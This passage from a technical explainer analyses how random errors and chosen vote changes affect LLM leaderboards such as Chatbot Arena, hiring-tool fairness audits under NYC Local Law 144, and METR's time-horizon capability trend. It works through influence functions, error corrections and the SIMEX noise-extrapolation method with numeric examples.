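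The exact figures are less reliable, because the paper reports no repeated draws. The printed changes in rank also don't always match the ranks. The paper marks Llama-2-13b-chat's rise from 39th to 32nd as five places instead of seven, and its rise from 39th to 28th as nine instead of eleven. The abstract's figure of "up to 5 places" for 10% bad votes of either kind is too low for the votes that favored one model.

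Llama-2-7b-chat's result at 1% is also odd, because the model fell two places when votes changed in its favor. In the Bradley-Terry model, turning a loss into a win cannot lower the winner's rank. The fall must have come from some other part of the simulation, perhaps the votes that the new ones replaced.

Nobody knows which of the three rates is realistic, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the share of careless voters. A vote records a preference, so it can't be checked against an answer key. They also asked four computer science students to compare responses to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students rated five aspects of the responses for four pairs of models. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was never above 0.27 and was below zero in 5 of the 20 combinations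 of aspect and model pair. Because voters can disagree this much even under careful conditions, a platform can't identify careless votes just by looking for disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues argue that such disagreement isn't simply noise. If two models do equally well on many real requests, people will split evenly between them, and the leaderboard should show a small gap. A random vote is an error only when a careful voter would have had a preference. An analyst who treats every disagreement as an error will inject too much noise into the test.

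### Finding the most influential votes

Random corruption shows what careless voting would typically do. Two later studies instead looked for the smallest set of votes that could change the ranking. Trying every set is impossible, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000, according to *Study*, an MIT News article on the first study. Both studies therefore use *influence functions*, which estimate each vote's effect from a single fit.

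To find the votes that keep A ahead of B, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. For each vote n between models i and j, record the predicted probability pₙ that i wins.
2. Compute the surprise yₙ − pₙ, where yₙ is 1 if i won and 0 if j won. An expected win gives a small number and an upset a large one.
3. Write each match as a list xₙ with 1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for every other model. Compute H = Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ, which measures how firmly the record as a whole fixes the strengths. One strength has to stay at zero, because only differences between strengths matter.
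4. Estimate how removing vote n would change the strengths, which is −H⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ). The entry for A minus the entry for B is the change in A's lead.
5. Sort the votes by this change and select those that reduce the lead most, until their combined effect is larger than the lead.
6. Remove the selected votes, fit the model again and check that B is now ahead.

Suppose A and B have met 1,000 times and A won 520. A's lead is ln(520/480) = 0.080, and H is 1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 250. Removing one of A's wins reduces the lead by about 0.48/250 = 0.0019, so the method predicts that 42 removals will put B ahead. The exact number is 41. Flipping a win reduces the lead by about 1/250, which suggests that 20 flips are enough, but 20 produce a tie and B needs 21. The last step catches such mistakes. Flipping each vote at random with a probability of 5% changes about 50 votes, but puts B ahead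 in only about 0.4% of copies.

The example also shows why flipping usually takes about half as many votes as removing. In an even match, removing a win lowers a model's wins relative to the expected number by half a win, whereas flipping it lowers them by a whole win. The difference is smaller for upsets. If a model had a 90% chance of winning and lost, removing that loss helps it almost as much as turning it into a win.

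Anyone programming the method should check their formula against step 4, because the Bradley-Terry version printed in the first of the two studies has an extra factor of pₙ(1 − pₙ). That factor doesn't follow from the study's own general formula, and including it would understate the effect of upsets. The second study uses the formula in step 4. It also divides the estimate for a removed vote by 1 − hₙ, where hₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙᵀH⁻¹xₙ, because removing a vote changes H slightly.

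### How few votes change first place

In the 2026 revision of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 2 of the 57,477 votes changed the leader of Chatbot Arena. The lead passed between two successive previews of GPT-4. The text is inconsistent about which of them led before the votes were removed, but both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, so that model must have moved up to first.

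Both losses were to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Both times, GPT-5.1 picked GPT-4's response as the one a typical user would have preferred. Votes like these can be ordinary, unplanned errors. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which response was better.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to flipped and added votes. The table shows how many changes each study needed to replace the leader. Both studies included sports results for comparison.

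| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
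| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The studies agree on three datasets and differ on four. They differ partly because neither search is certain to find the smallest set. Votes that matter only in combination can look unimportant one at a time, so the number of changes each study reports is enough, but a smaller number might be too. Ties don't explain the differences, since both studies count them the same way.

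The data may also differ slightly. Vision Arena has 29,845 votes in one study and 29,849 in the other, and when a lead depends on two votes, a small difference in preparing the data can change that number. For WebDev Arena, the 179 removals that Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed are probably far more than the minimum. Huang and colleagues needed only 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also needed 15 times as many removals as flips on this dataset, but at most twice as many on every other.

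They also found that nine added votes could change the leader of Chatbot Arena, even when the search chose only the pairings and the higher-rated model won every added match. A model's rating rises slightly even when it wins as expected, because it had some chance of losing, so extra matches for the second-placed model can move it ahead of the first. Whoever decides the pairings can therefore affect a close ranking without changing any preferences.

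Lower positions can be even less stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change which models were in the top three on Chatbot Arena, but only three to change the top five and one to change the top ten.

Votes can also disappear in blocks, for instance when a site retires a model and drops its matches. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the model with the greatest estimated influence on the ranking, which eliminated 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places. In MT-Bench, removing a model chosen the same way eliminated 30% of the votes but did not change the order of the others.

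### The same number of random changes

Changing the same small number of votes at random has almost no effect. On Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues made up to 30 changes and measured Kendall's tau. Thirty chosen flips lowered it to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 model pairs changed order. Thirty chosen removals lowered it to about 0.994, or about 6 pairs. Random changes left it close to 1.

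That comparison is weak evidence about careless voting, because 30 votes are only 0.05% of the record. Huang and colleagues also tried larger random deletions, with 100 repetitions for each dataset. When they deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of runs. When they deleted 0.1%, the leader stayed the same in 97% of runs. On the other datasets, including the AI-judged version of Chatbot Arena, no random deletion of 1% changed the leader.

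A reversal rate of 23% is high for such mild corruption, and flipping votes at random would cause more reversals than deleting them at random. Deleting a vote removes only the difference between the result and the prediction, while flipping it changes the result by a whole win. If the leading models win about three quarters of their matches, flips cause a little over twice as much scatter as deletions. By this rough calculation, flipping 1% of the votes at random would change the leader in more than a third of copies.

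For this leaderboard, then, the conclusion "A has the highest score" fails under random corruption as well as chosen corruption. In Vision Arena, by contrast, removing 28 chosen votes (0.09%) changed the leader, but deleting ten times as many at random never did. A small count from an influence search therefore doesn't show that ordinary errors threaten the conclusion. To find that out, an analyst has to simulate them.

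### Why MT-Bench needed more changes

Changing the leader in MT-Bench from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 votes, or 2.7% of the total. That share is nearly 800 times the share needed on Chatbot Arena. (MIT News gives an older count of 83 out of 2,575, probably from an analysis that left out ties.) MT-Bench has 80 carefully designed questions, and its 58 voters were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and more expert voters made the ranking more stable.

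Part of the difference comes from the number of models rather than from quality. MT-Bench compares only six models, so the average model takes part in a third of all votes. With 64 models, the average is about 3%. Changing a given proportion of the average model's results therefore affects a share of all votes about 11 times larger in MT-Bench. As a share of the average model's votes, the removals needed were about 8% for MT-Bench and 0.1% for the leaderboard with 64 models, which is still a large difference.

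The size of the lead probably explains most of what remains. When Huang and colleagues took out every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed model, the number of removals needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Without the models in second to fifth place, it rose to 63. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that swapping second and third place within MT-Bench, with the same questions and voters, took only 13 removals.

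The evidence that expert voters make the leader harder to change is weaker. When AI judges replaced the experts on MT-Bench, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%. Among the ten tennis players, whose ranking involved no questions or voters, it took 2.2% of the results. Careful questions may have widened the gaps between models, but neither study varied the questions or the voters while keeping the models the same, so they can't separate the effects of questions and voters from the choice of models.

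### When the change must clear the confidence intervals

The confidence intervals of two models separated by two votes overlap, so a careful reader would call them tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlapped.

They tested one boundary in each dataset, choosing the one where the ranking looked easiest to change. On Chatbot Arena, it was the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place. Flipping one vote was enough to swap the two models, and flipping 12 put the lower one clearly ahead. Removing votes instead took 2 for a swap and 19 for a clear lead. On MT-Bench, the boundary between second and third place took 7 flips for a swap and 33 for a clear lead.

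The paper gives an average increase of 13 times, which matches the average of 12.6 for flips in its results. For removals, the average is about 32 on the six datasets where the search succeeded, mainly because WebDev Arena went from 3 removals to 342. On five of the seven datasets, adding votes, up to 5% of the record, never produced a clear lead.

Even so, 12 flips are only 0.02% of the Chatbot Arena votes. Requiring intervals that don't overlap makes a ranking much harder to overturn, but it doesn't protect against a few well-chosen changes. Huang and colleagues found the same when they ranked models by bootstrap intervals. In some arenas, a model lost sole first place after they removed a small share of the votes.

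They argue that the two findings are compatible, because an interval measures how much the result would vary with a new sample of votes, while the influence search tests whether a few of the existing votes determine the result. The usual intervals also assume that the votes are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful when the same people vote many times.

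## Fairness audits with wrong labels or wrong group records

A fairness audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, so it needs a record of each person's group, which accuracy scores and leaderboards don't require. Random errors in these records tend to hide unequal treatment, while random errors in other labels can make a fair system look biased.

### What the audit computes

The simplest measure is the *selection rate*, the share of a group's members whom the system picks, such as for a job interview. Other audits compare error rates. The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the system picks, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it picks. An audit of *calibration* checks whether the system's stated probabilities are accurate. If the system gives each of 100 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, about 90 should repay. Unlike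 selection rates, error rates and calibration require *outcome labels*, which record who was qualified or who repaid.

The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. In their example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the ratio for women is 0.8, just enough to pass.

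### Why wrong group records hide disparity

Consider a constructed example with 8,000 applicants, of whom 10% belong to a minority. A hiring tool selects 300 of the 800 minority applicants (37.5%) and 3,600 of the 7,200 others (50%). The true impact ratio is 0.75, which fails. Now suppose that random errors put 5% of each group's members under the other group. The expected counts are:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
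|---|---|---|---|
| Minority members with a correct record | 760 | 285 | 37.5% |
| Majority members with a wrong record | 360 | 180 | 50.0% |
| Everyone listed as minority | 1,120 | 465 | 41.5% |
| Everyone listed as majority | 6,880 | 3,435 | 49.9% |

The measured ratio is 0.83, so the tool passes. Only 68% of the people listed as minority belong to the minority, and the others raise the group's measured selection rate. An error rate of about 2.7% would be enough to raise the ratio to 0.8.

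Nearly all of the distortion comes from majority members misfiled as minority members. If clerks misfiled 5% of the majority and none of the minority, the ratio would still be 0.83. Misfiling only the minority at the same rate would give 0.75, because adding 40 people to a group of more than 7,000 hardly changes its average.

The general formula follows from the same counts. Let m be the minority's true share of applicants and ρ the noise rate. The minority's recorded share is q = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)m. True minority members make up m(1 − ρ)/q of the people listed as minority and mρ/(1 − q) of those listed as majority. The recorded gap in selection rates is the true gap times the difference between these two shares, which simplifies to

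(1 − 2ρ)m(1 − m) / (q(1 − q)).

For two groups of equal size, this equals 1 − 2ρ, which is also the factor by which symmetric noise shrinks the gap between two accuracy scores. Noise removes more of the gap between the groups when the minority is smaller. In the next table, the selection rates stay at 37.5% and 50% and the noise rate stays at 5%.

| Minority's true share | Share of those listed as minority who belong to it | Measured impact ratio |
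|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.77 |
| 25% | 86% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.88 |
| 2% | 28% | 0.93 |

As with the inaccurate judge in the safety example, injecting further errors would not expose the mistake. A second round of 5% flips raises the average ratio from 0.83 to 0.87, and almost every corrupted copy passes. At a noise rate of 50%, both groups have the same expected selection rate and the ratio is about 1, so an employer with bad records is more likely to pass the four-fifths rule. When a tool passes, the auditor has to correct for the errors already in the record instead of adding more.

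### Correcting for a known error rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for group records. If the record covers N people and both groups have the same noise rate, the estimated number who truly belong to the minority is

(recorded count − ρN) / (1 − 2ρ).

The auditor applies this formula once to the applicants and once to the people selected. In the example, the corrected number of minority applicants is (1,120 − 400)/0.9 = 800. The tool selected 3,900 people, so the corrected number of selected minority members is (465 − 195)/0.9 = 300. Subtracting these numbers from the totals gives the majority's numbers, and the ratio is again 0.75.

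If the two groups have different error rates, with a share α of minority members listed as majority and a share β of majority members listed as minority, the formula becomes (recorded count − βN)/(1 − α − β). With more than two groups, the auditor needs to know how often members of each group are listed under each of the others, and then solves a set of linear equations.

The corrected ratio is itself uncertain. If a recheck puts the noise rate between 3% and 7%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.69, and every value in that range fails. But even if the rate is exactly 5%, treating the 8,000 applicants as a sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.84, which includes passing values. The auditor could then say that the measured pass is unreliable, but not that the tool fails.

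Rechecking everyone listed as minority may work better than any formula. These 1,120 applicants are only 14% of the record, but they include the 360 misfiled people who cause the problem. Correcting just those 360 entries lowers the ratio to 0.75.

The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely for selected and rejected applicants. Suppose staff verify the recorded group of every selected applicant, while 5% of rejected applicants remain under the wrong group. The record then lists 955 minority applicants, of whom the tool selected 300, and the ratio is 0.61, which exaggerates the disparity. An auditor who suspects that the error rates differ should estimate them separately for selected and rejected applicants.

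Errors can also depend on selection for less obvious reasons. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, note that organizations without demographic data may infer it, using human labelers or algorithms that work from names, locations or photographs. If the hiring tool also uses names, people whose names lead to a wrong group record may have unusual selection rates, and neither the simple correction nor random flips would be appropriate.

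### Wrong outcome labels

Errors in outcome labels can create a disparity where none exists. Take a tool that picks 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both of two groups. Half of group A is qualified, but only 10% of group B. If 5% of the outcome labels flip at random, the expected results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate with correct labels | 80% | 80% |
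| True-positive rate with 5% flipped | 76.5% | 57.5% |
| False-positive rate with correct labels | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate with 5% flipped | 13.5% | 10.4% |

The tool now appears to miss a far larger share of the qualified people in group B, because almost a third of those listed as qualified in that group are not, and the tool correctly rejects most of them. This effect depends on how common qualified people are in each group, not on the size of the groups. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore check the labels before blaming the system.

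Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) ran the main experiment on outcome labels in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*. They trained models on six tasks, such as predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then kept each model fixed, flipped between 0% and 30% of the test labels uniformly at random, and remeasured calibration for the largest and smallest demographic groups.

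Their main measure was the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the analyst sorts predictions into ten bins by the model's confidence and takes the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin. The analyst then averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. On every task, the smaller group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage. On the income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. Other measures, including false-positive rates, showed the same pattern.

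Adebayo and colleagues explain that flipping even a few labels can have a dramatic effect in a small group. Recorded accuracy varies more between copies of the data with different random flips when a group is smaller, but its expected value doesn't change with group size. If a model is 90% accurate in both groups and 10% of the labels flip, the expected recorded accuracy is 82% in both, but the standard deviation across copies is 0.3 percentage points in a group of 10,000 and 3 points in a group of 100. Calibration error adds up absolute differences, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel, and the extra variation in small groups also raises their average calibration error.

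Group size may not explain the whole result, though. A percentage change depends on the starting value, so a rise from 1 point to 2 is a 100% increase, while a rise from 5 to 6 is only a 20% increase. The model's confidence also matters, because random flips pull recorded accuracy toward 50%. If 10% of test labels are flipped, a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by 8 points where its confidence is 90%, but by only 2 points where its confidence is 60%. A group whose outcomes are easy to predict could therefore show the larger error, even if it is the majority. An auditor repeating the experiment should report changes in percentage points, their spread across copies, and the model's average confidence in each group.

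As in the other experiments with uniform flips, the researchers treated the supplied labels as correct, and, as they acknowledge, the flips may not represent real labeling errors. They also flipped labels in the training data, which is a different test because it changes the model being audited.

### Audits that compare similar people

Some audits check *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions, rather than comparing groups. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies a common version that scores each person by how well their prediction agrees, on average, with those of their ten nearest neighbors, the people whose recorded characteristics are most like theirs. Errors in the recorded characteristics can change who counts as a neighbor, and so change the score, even when the predictions stay the same.

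*Audit volatility* is the average absolute change in these scores when someone repeatedly adds random errors to the characteristics. Maity measured it on three standard datasets, covering income, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, with 30 random draws for each setting. The errors took four forms:

- a shift drawn uniformly from all shifts up to a maximum size
- a shift drawn from a sphere
- normally distributed noise, cut off at the maximum
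- changes to only a few characteristics

With the same limit on size, volatility depended mainly on how many neighbors changed, and much less on the form of the errors.

The *separation margin*, the distance from a person to their nearest non-neighbor minus the distance to their farthest neighbor, helps predict how many of their neighbors will change. If no one's data move by more than ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε, so the margin can shrink by at most 4ε. A person whose margin exceeds 4ε is certain to keep the same neighbors and the same score. Volatility was highest on the reoffending data, where the margins were smaller. Using the median or a trimmed mean of the ten comparisons made the scores more stable than using the worst one.

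This guarantee suits small measurement errors better than wrong categories. Maity coded each category as a separate column of zeros and ones, so entering someone under the wrong occupation moves their record by √2, or about 1.4. A person would need a margin above 5.7 to be safe from such errors, whereas one of the main checks used an ε of 0.05. Volatility is an average change in a score, so an auditor with a pass mark still needs the reversal rate.

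### Answers that the system's owner has altered

An auditor without access to the records may have to query the system, and the system's owner can falsify the answers. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, simulated an auditor who repeatedly presents the system with one person from each group and learns which of them, if any, it favors. The auditor then uses the answers to estimate the difference between the groups' selection rates.

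The corruption in this experiment was only partly random. The owner had the same chance of being able to alter each answer, but chose wrong answers that increased the auditor's error. As a defense, the auditor asked about many similar sets of people and took the most common answer. On the reoffending data with a linear model, the average error in the estimated difference rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the owner could alter 40% of the answers. The error of a method for reconstructing the whole model rose from 0 to 0.074, and the owner concealed the disparity in one run out of five.

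The 40% result needs some caution. At that rate, the paper's formula requires at least 377 repeated questions per answer, but the method it describes draws them without repeats from only 256 similar sets. The comparison with an older method is also uneven, because that method's error of 0.05 came from an attack rate capped at 12%. An owner who lied consistently about one kind of applicant would also defeat the defense, because most answers to similar questions would then be false.

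### Missing group data under New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), requires impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that score applicants, the ratio compares groups by the share of applicants who score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

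Auditors must leave out people whose sex or race is unknown and report how many there are. Such gaps are common because, as the civil liberties group NYCLU points out, employers may have the information only if candidates volunteer it. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found that 83% lacked data on some applicants. In several, the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

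To see how much the gaps could matter, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are unknown, its true selection rate must lie between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

The city's illustration has 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and an impact ratio of 0.84. It also has 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 (if the tool selected none of them) to 1.27 (if it selected all of them). Both figures divide the selection rate for Black applicants by the recorded rate of the most selected group.

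Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The assumption is very pessimistic, since the missing people can't all belong to every group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. That figure still allows for the tool having rejected every missing member of the group in question. In the city's illustration, a proportional share would be about 38 Black applicants, and the ratio would drop below 0.8 only if the tool had selected 6 or fewer of them. Their selection rate would then be at most 16%, compared with 44% for the Black applicants on record.

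Missing group data don't bias the impact ratio if selected and rejected members of each group are equally likely to report their group. But a modest difference in reporting rates can change the audit's result. In the earlier example with 8,000 applicants, suppose 90% of the selected minority members report their group but only 80% of the rejected ones do. The recorded minority selection rate is then 270/670, or 40.3%. If the majority's recorded rate is still 50%, the impact ratio is 0.81 and the tool passes. An auditor can simulate this by deleting group entries at different rates for selected and rejected people. Deleting them completely at random would leave the average ratio almost unchanged.

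The law's many small categories make the results sensitive to single entries. In the city's first illustration, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, an impact ratio of 0.79. If one selected applicant from another group were mistakenly listed as a Native American woman, the ratio would rise to 0.85. Auditors may exclude a category with less than 2% of the data, including this one, but a percentage cutoff doesn't guarantee a minimum number of people. In a second illustration, with 168 applicants, the 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up more than 2%. Three of them scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. If the fourth man's score were wrongly recorded as above the median, their rate would become 100%, and the impact ratio of every other group would fall by a quarter.

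Some audits had problems that no correction could fix. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some cases the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same expected rate, so with enough applicants the audit's impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Other tables listed selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

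Group data may soon become scarcer. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent a rule for White House review on October 16, 2026 that would withdraw most of the agency's guidance on selection procedures, probably including how to identify adverse impact. A separate proposal by the EEOC (2026) would end the workforce reports whose race and sex categories the New York audits use. Together with a planned repeal of record-keeping requirements, these changes could remove the main federal obligation to collect applicants' demographic data. New York City's audit law doesn't depend on the federal guidance, but its auditors could have even more applicants of unknown race or sex.

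## Capability trends: noise in METR's task lengths

A *time horizon* expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human work. The evaluation organization METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model can work by itself.

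Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). If β is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and on a flatter curve it is a smaller fraction. They then plotted the horizons against release dates and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

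Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph*. In policy, the chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Kwa and colleagues write that many leading developers have committed to basing their safety measures on capability tests.

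### The random-noise test of 2025

People can take very different times to complete the same task. In the original study, 148 tasks had human timings, and researchers estimated the lengths of another 21. Kwa and colleagues tested whether errors in these lengths would change the predicted date at which a model reaches a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of human times, recalculated the date, and repeated this 10,000 times.

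The paper shows the resulting dates only as a box plot, next to those for other sources of error. It marks the quartiles and the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a reader can find the reversal rate only for deadlines that match one of them. If the 90th percentile were the end of 2030, for example, the conclusion "a one-month horizon arrives by the end of 2030" would be false in 10% of copies. The paper's central estimate for the one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa describes the effect of the added noise as minimal.

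Errors in task lengths have little effect on the date. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an error tends to move many horizons in the same direction, which changes the level of the trend more than its slope. An error in the level matters little because the horizon doubles quickly. If every horizon were 50% too long, the true date would be only about four months later.

Kwa argues that even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the estimated doubling time, since the lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. That range contains 13.3 doublings. If the shortest tasks were measured correctly and the overstatement rose steadily to a factor of two for the longest, the range would appear to contain 14.3 doublings, and the estimated doubling time would be 7% too short.

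But the same error could badly distort the most recent part of the trend. Kwa estimates about sixfold growth in the nine months after the paper, a doubling every 3.5 months. If all the exaggeration occurred in those months, the true growth would be threefold, a doubling every 5.7 months. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Changing task lengths by independent random factors can't test for this, because each factor is as likely to shorten a long task as to lengthen it.

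The test also did not show how accurate any single model's horizon was. When METR ran it, the best model's horizon was under two hours, and the longest tasks took 30 hours. By February 2026, the best model was succeeding at some of the hardest tasks, so there were few failures from which to estimate its horizon.

### How large the errors are

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimated the errors and tried to remove their effect. By then the test had about 230 tasks. If people had completed a task, METR used the geometric mean of their times, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. If it had no usable timings, an expert estimated the length.

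Barry used a common noise model, in which each recorded time has an independent multiplicative error. Under this model, the spread in times among people who completed the same task shows how large the errors tend to be. For the expert estimates, Barry compared them with recorded times on tasks that had both, treating the recorded times as correct.

| Source of the recorded length | Standard deviation of the error (natural logarithm) | 80% of lengths fall within |
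|---|---|---|
| One person's time | 0.78 | about 3 times the true length |
| Average of four people's times | 0.39 | about 1.6 times |
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | about 4 times |

The second row follows from the first, because averaging n independent times divides the variance by n. The figure for estimates could be too low for the tasks that matter most, because Barry could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had finished, and experts may find it harder to judge tasks that nobody has finished.

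### Why errors centered on the truth bias the curve

The longest recorded task lengths will tend to be too long even if experts are as likely to overestimate a task's length as to underestimate it by the same factor. A task recorded at 16 hours could be an overestimated 8-hour task or an underestimated 32-hour task. If 8-hour tasks are more common than 32-hour ones, overestimates will be more common than underestimates among the tasks recorded at 16 hours.

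A constructed example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true lengths have a median of 30 minutes and are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three doublings. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, about the same as Barry's figure for expert estimates. The typical true length of a task is then closer to the median than its recorded length by a factor of

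b = 3²/(3² + 1.5²) = 0.8.

A recorded length of 16 hours is five doublings above the median, so the typical true length is four doublings above the median, or 8 hours. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that truly take 8 hours will therefore succeed half the time on tasks recorded at 16 hours.

Errors also flatten the curve. Tasks with the same recorded length have a mixture of true lengths, so success falls more gradually as the recorded length increases. This pushes the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. If β is 1 for the true lengths, the horizons in the example are:

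| True 50% horizon | Recorded 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Recorded 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 28 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 2 hours | 2.1 hours |

For the strongest model, the two effects nearly cancel at 80% but not at 50%. The errors also make the doubling time look 20% too short, because the recorded 50% horizon doubles ten times from the weakest model to the strongest, while the true one doubles eight times. METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a wider spread than in this example, so errors of the same size should distort METR's long-run trend less.

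### Removing the noise with SIMEX

The true lengths are unknown, so nobody can simply refit the curve without the errors. *SIMEX*, short for simulation-extrapolation, instead measures what happens as the errors grow and extends the pattern backward. The amount of added noise is λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much error variance as the record already contains. The total error variance is then 1 + λ times the original, so λ = −1 corresponds to a record with no errors. Barry applied the method as follows:

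1. Choose several values of λ above zero.
2. For each value, make 200 copies of the task lengths. Multiply each length by a random factor whose logarithm has a variance of λ × 0.78²/n if n people completed the task, or λ × 1.05² if an expert estimated it. Leave the shortest tasks, which METR timed in a different way, unchanged.
3. Fit the success curve again in every copy and record the horizon.
4. Divide each horizon by the original one and fit the curve e^(cλ) to these ratios, where c is the rate at which the horizon grows with the noise.
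5. Set λ to −1, which gives an estimated horizon of e^(−c) times the original.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, the original 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the SIMEX estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes. This gives a c of about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon by 57%, to nearly 19 hours. In contrast, SIMEX raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

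The extrapolation is very uncertain because it extends the curve into a region where no data can exist. At about λ = 1, 95% of the noised copies gave changes between no effect and a 150% increase. If the noise truly had no effect, the horizon would need no correction. If it increased the horizon by 150%, the corrected estimate would be the original divided by 2.5, or 4.8 hours. Barry concludes that a reduction of 0% to 60% is possible.

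Barry repeated the analysis with other curves:

| Curve | 50% horizon after SIMEX | Change | 80% horizon after SIMEX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with success limited to 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic with the same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

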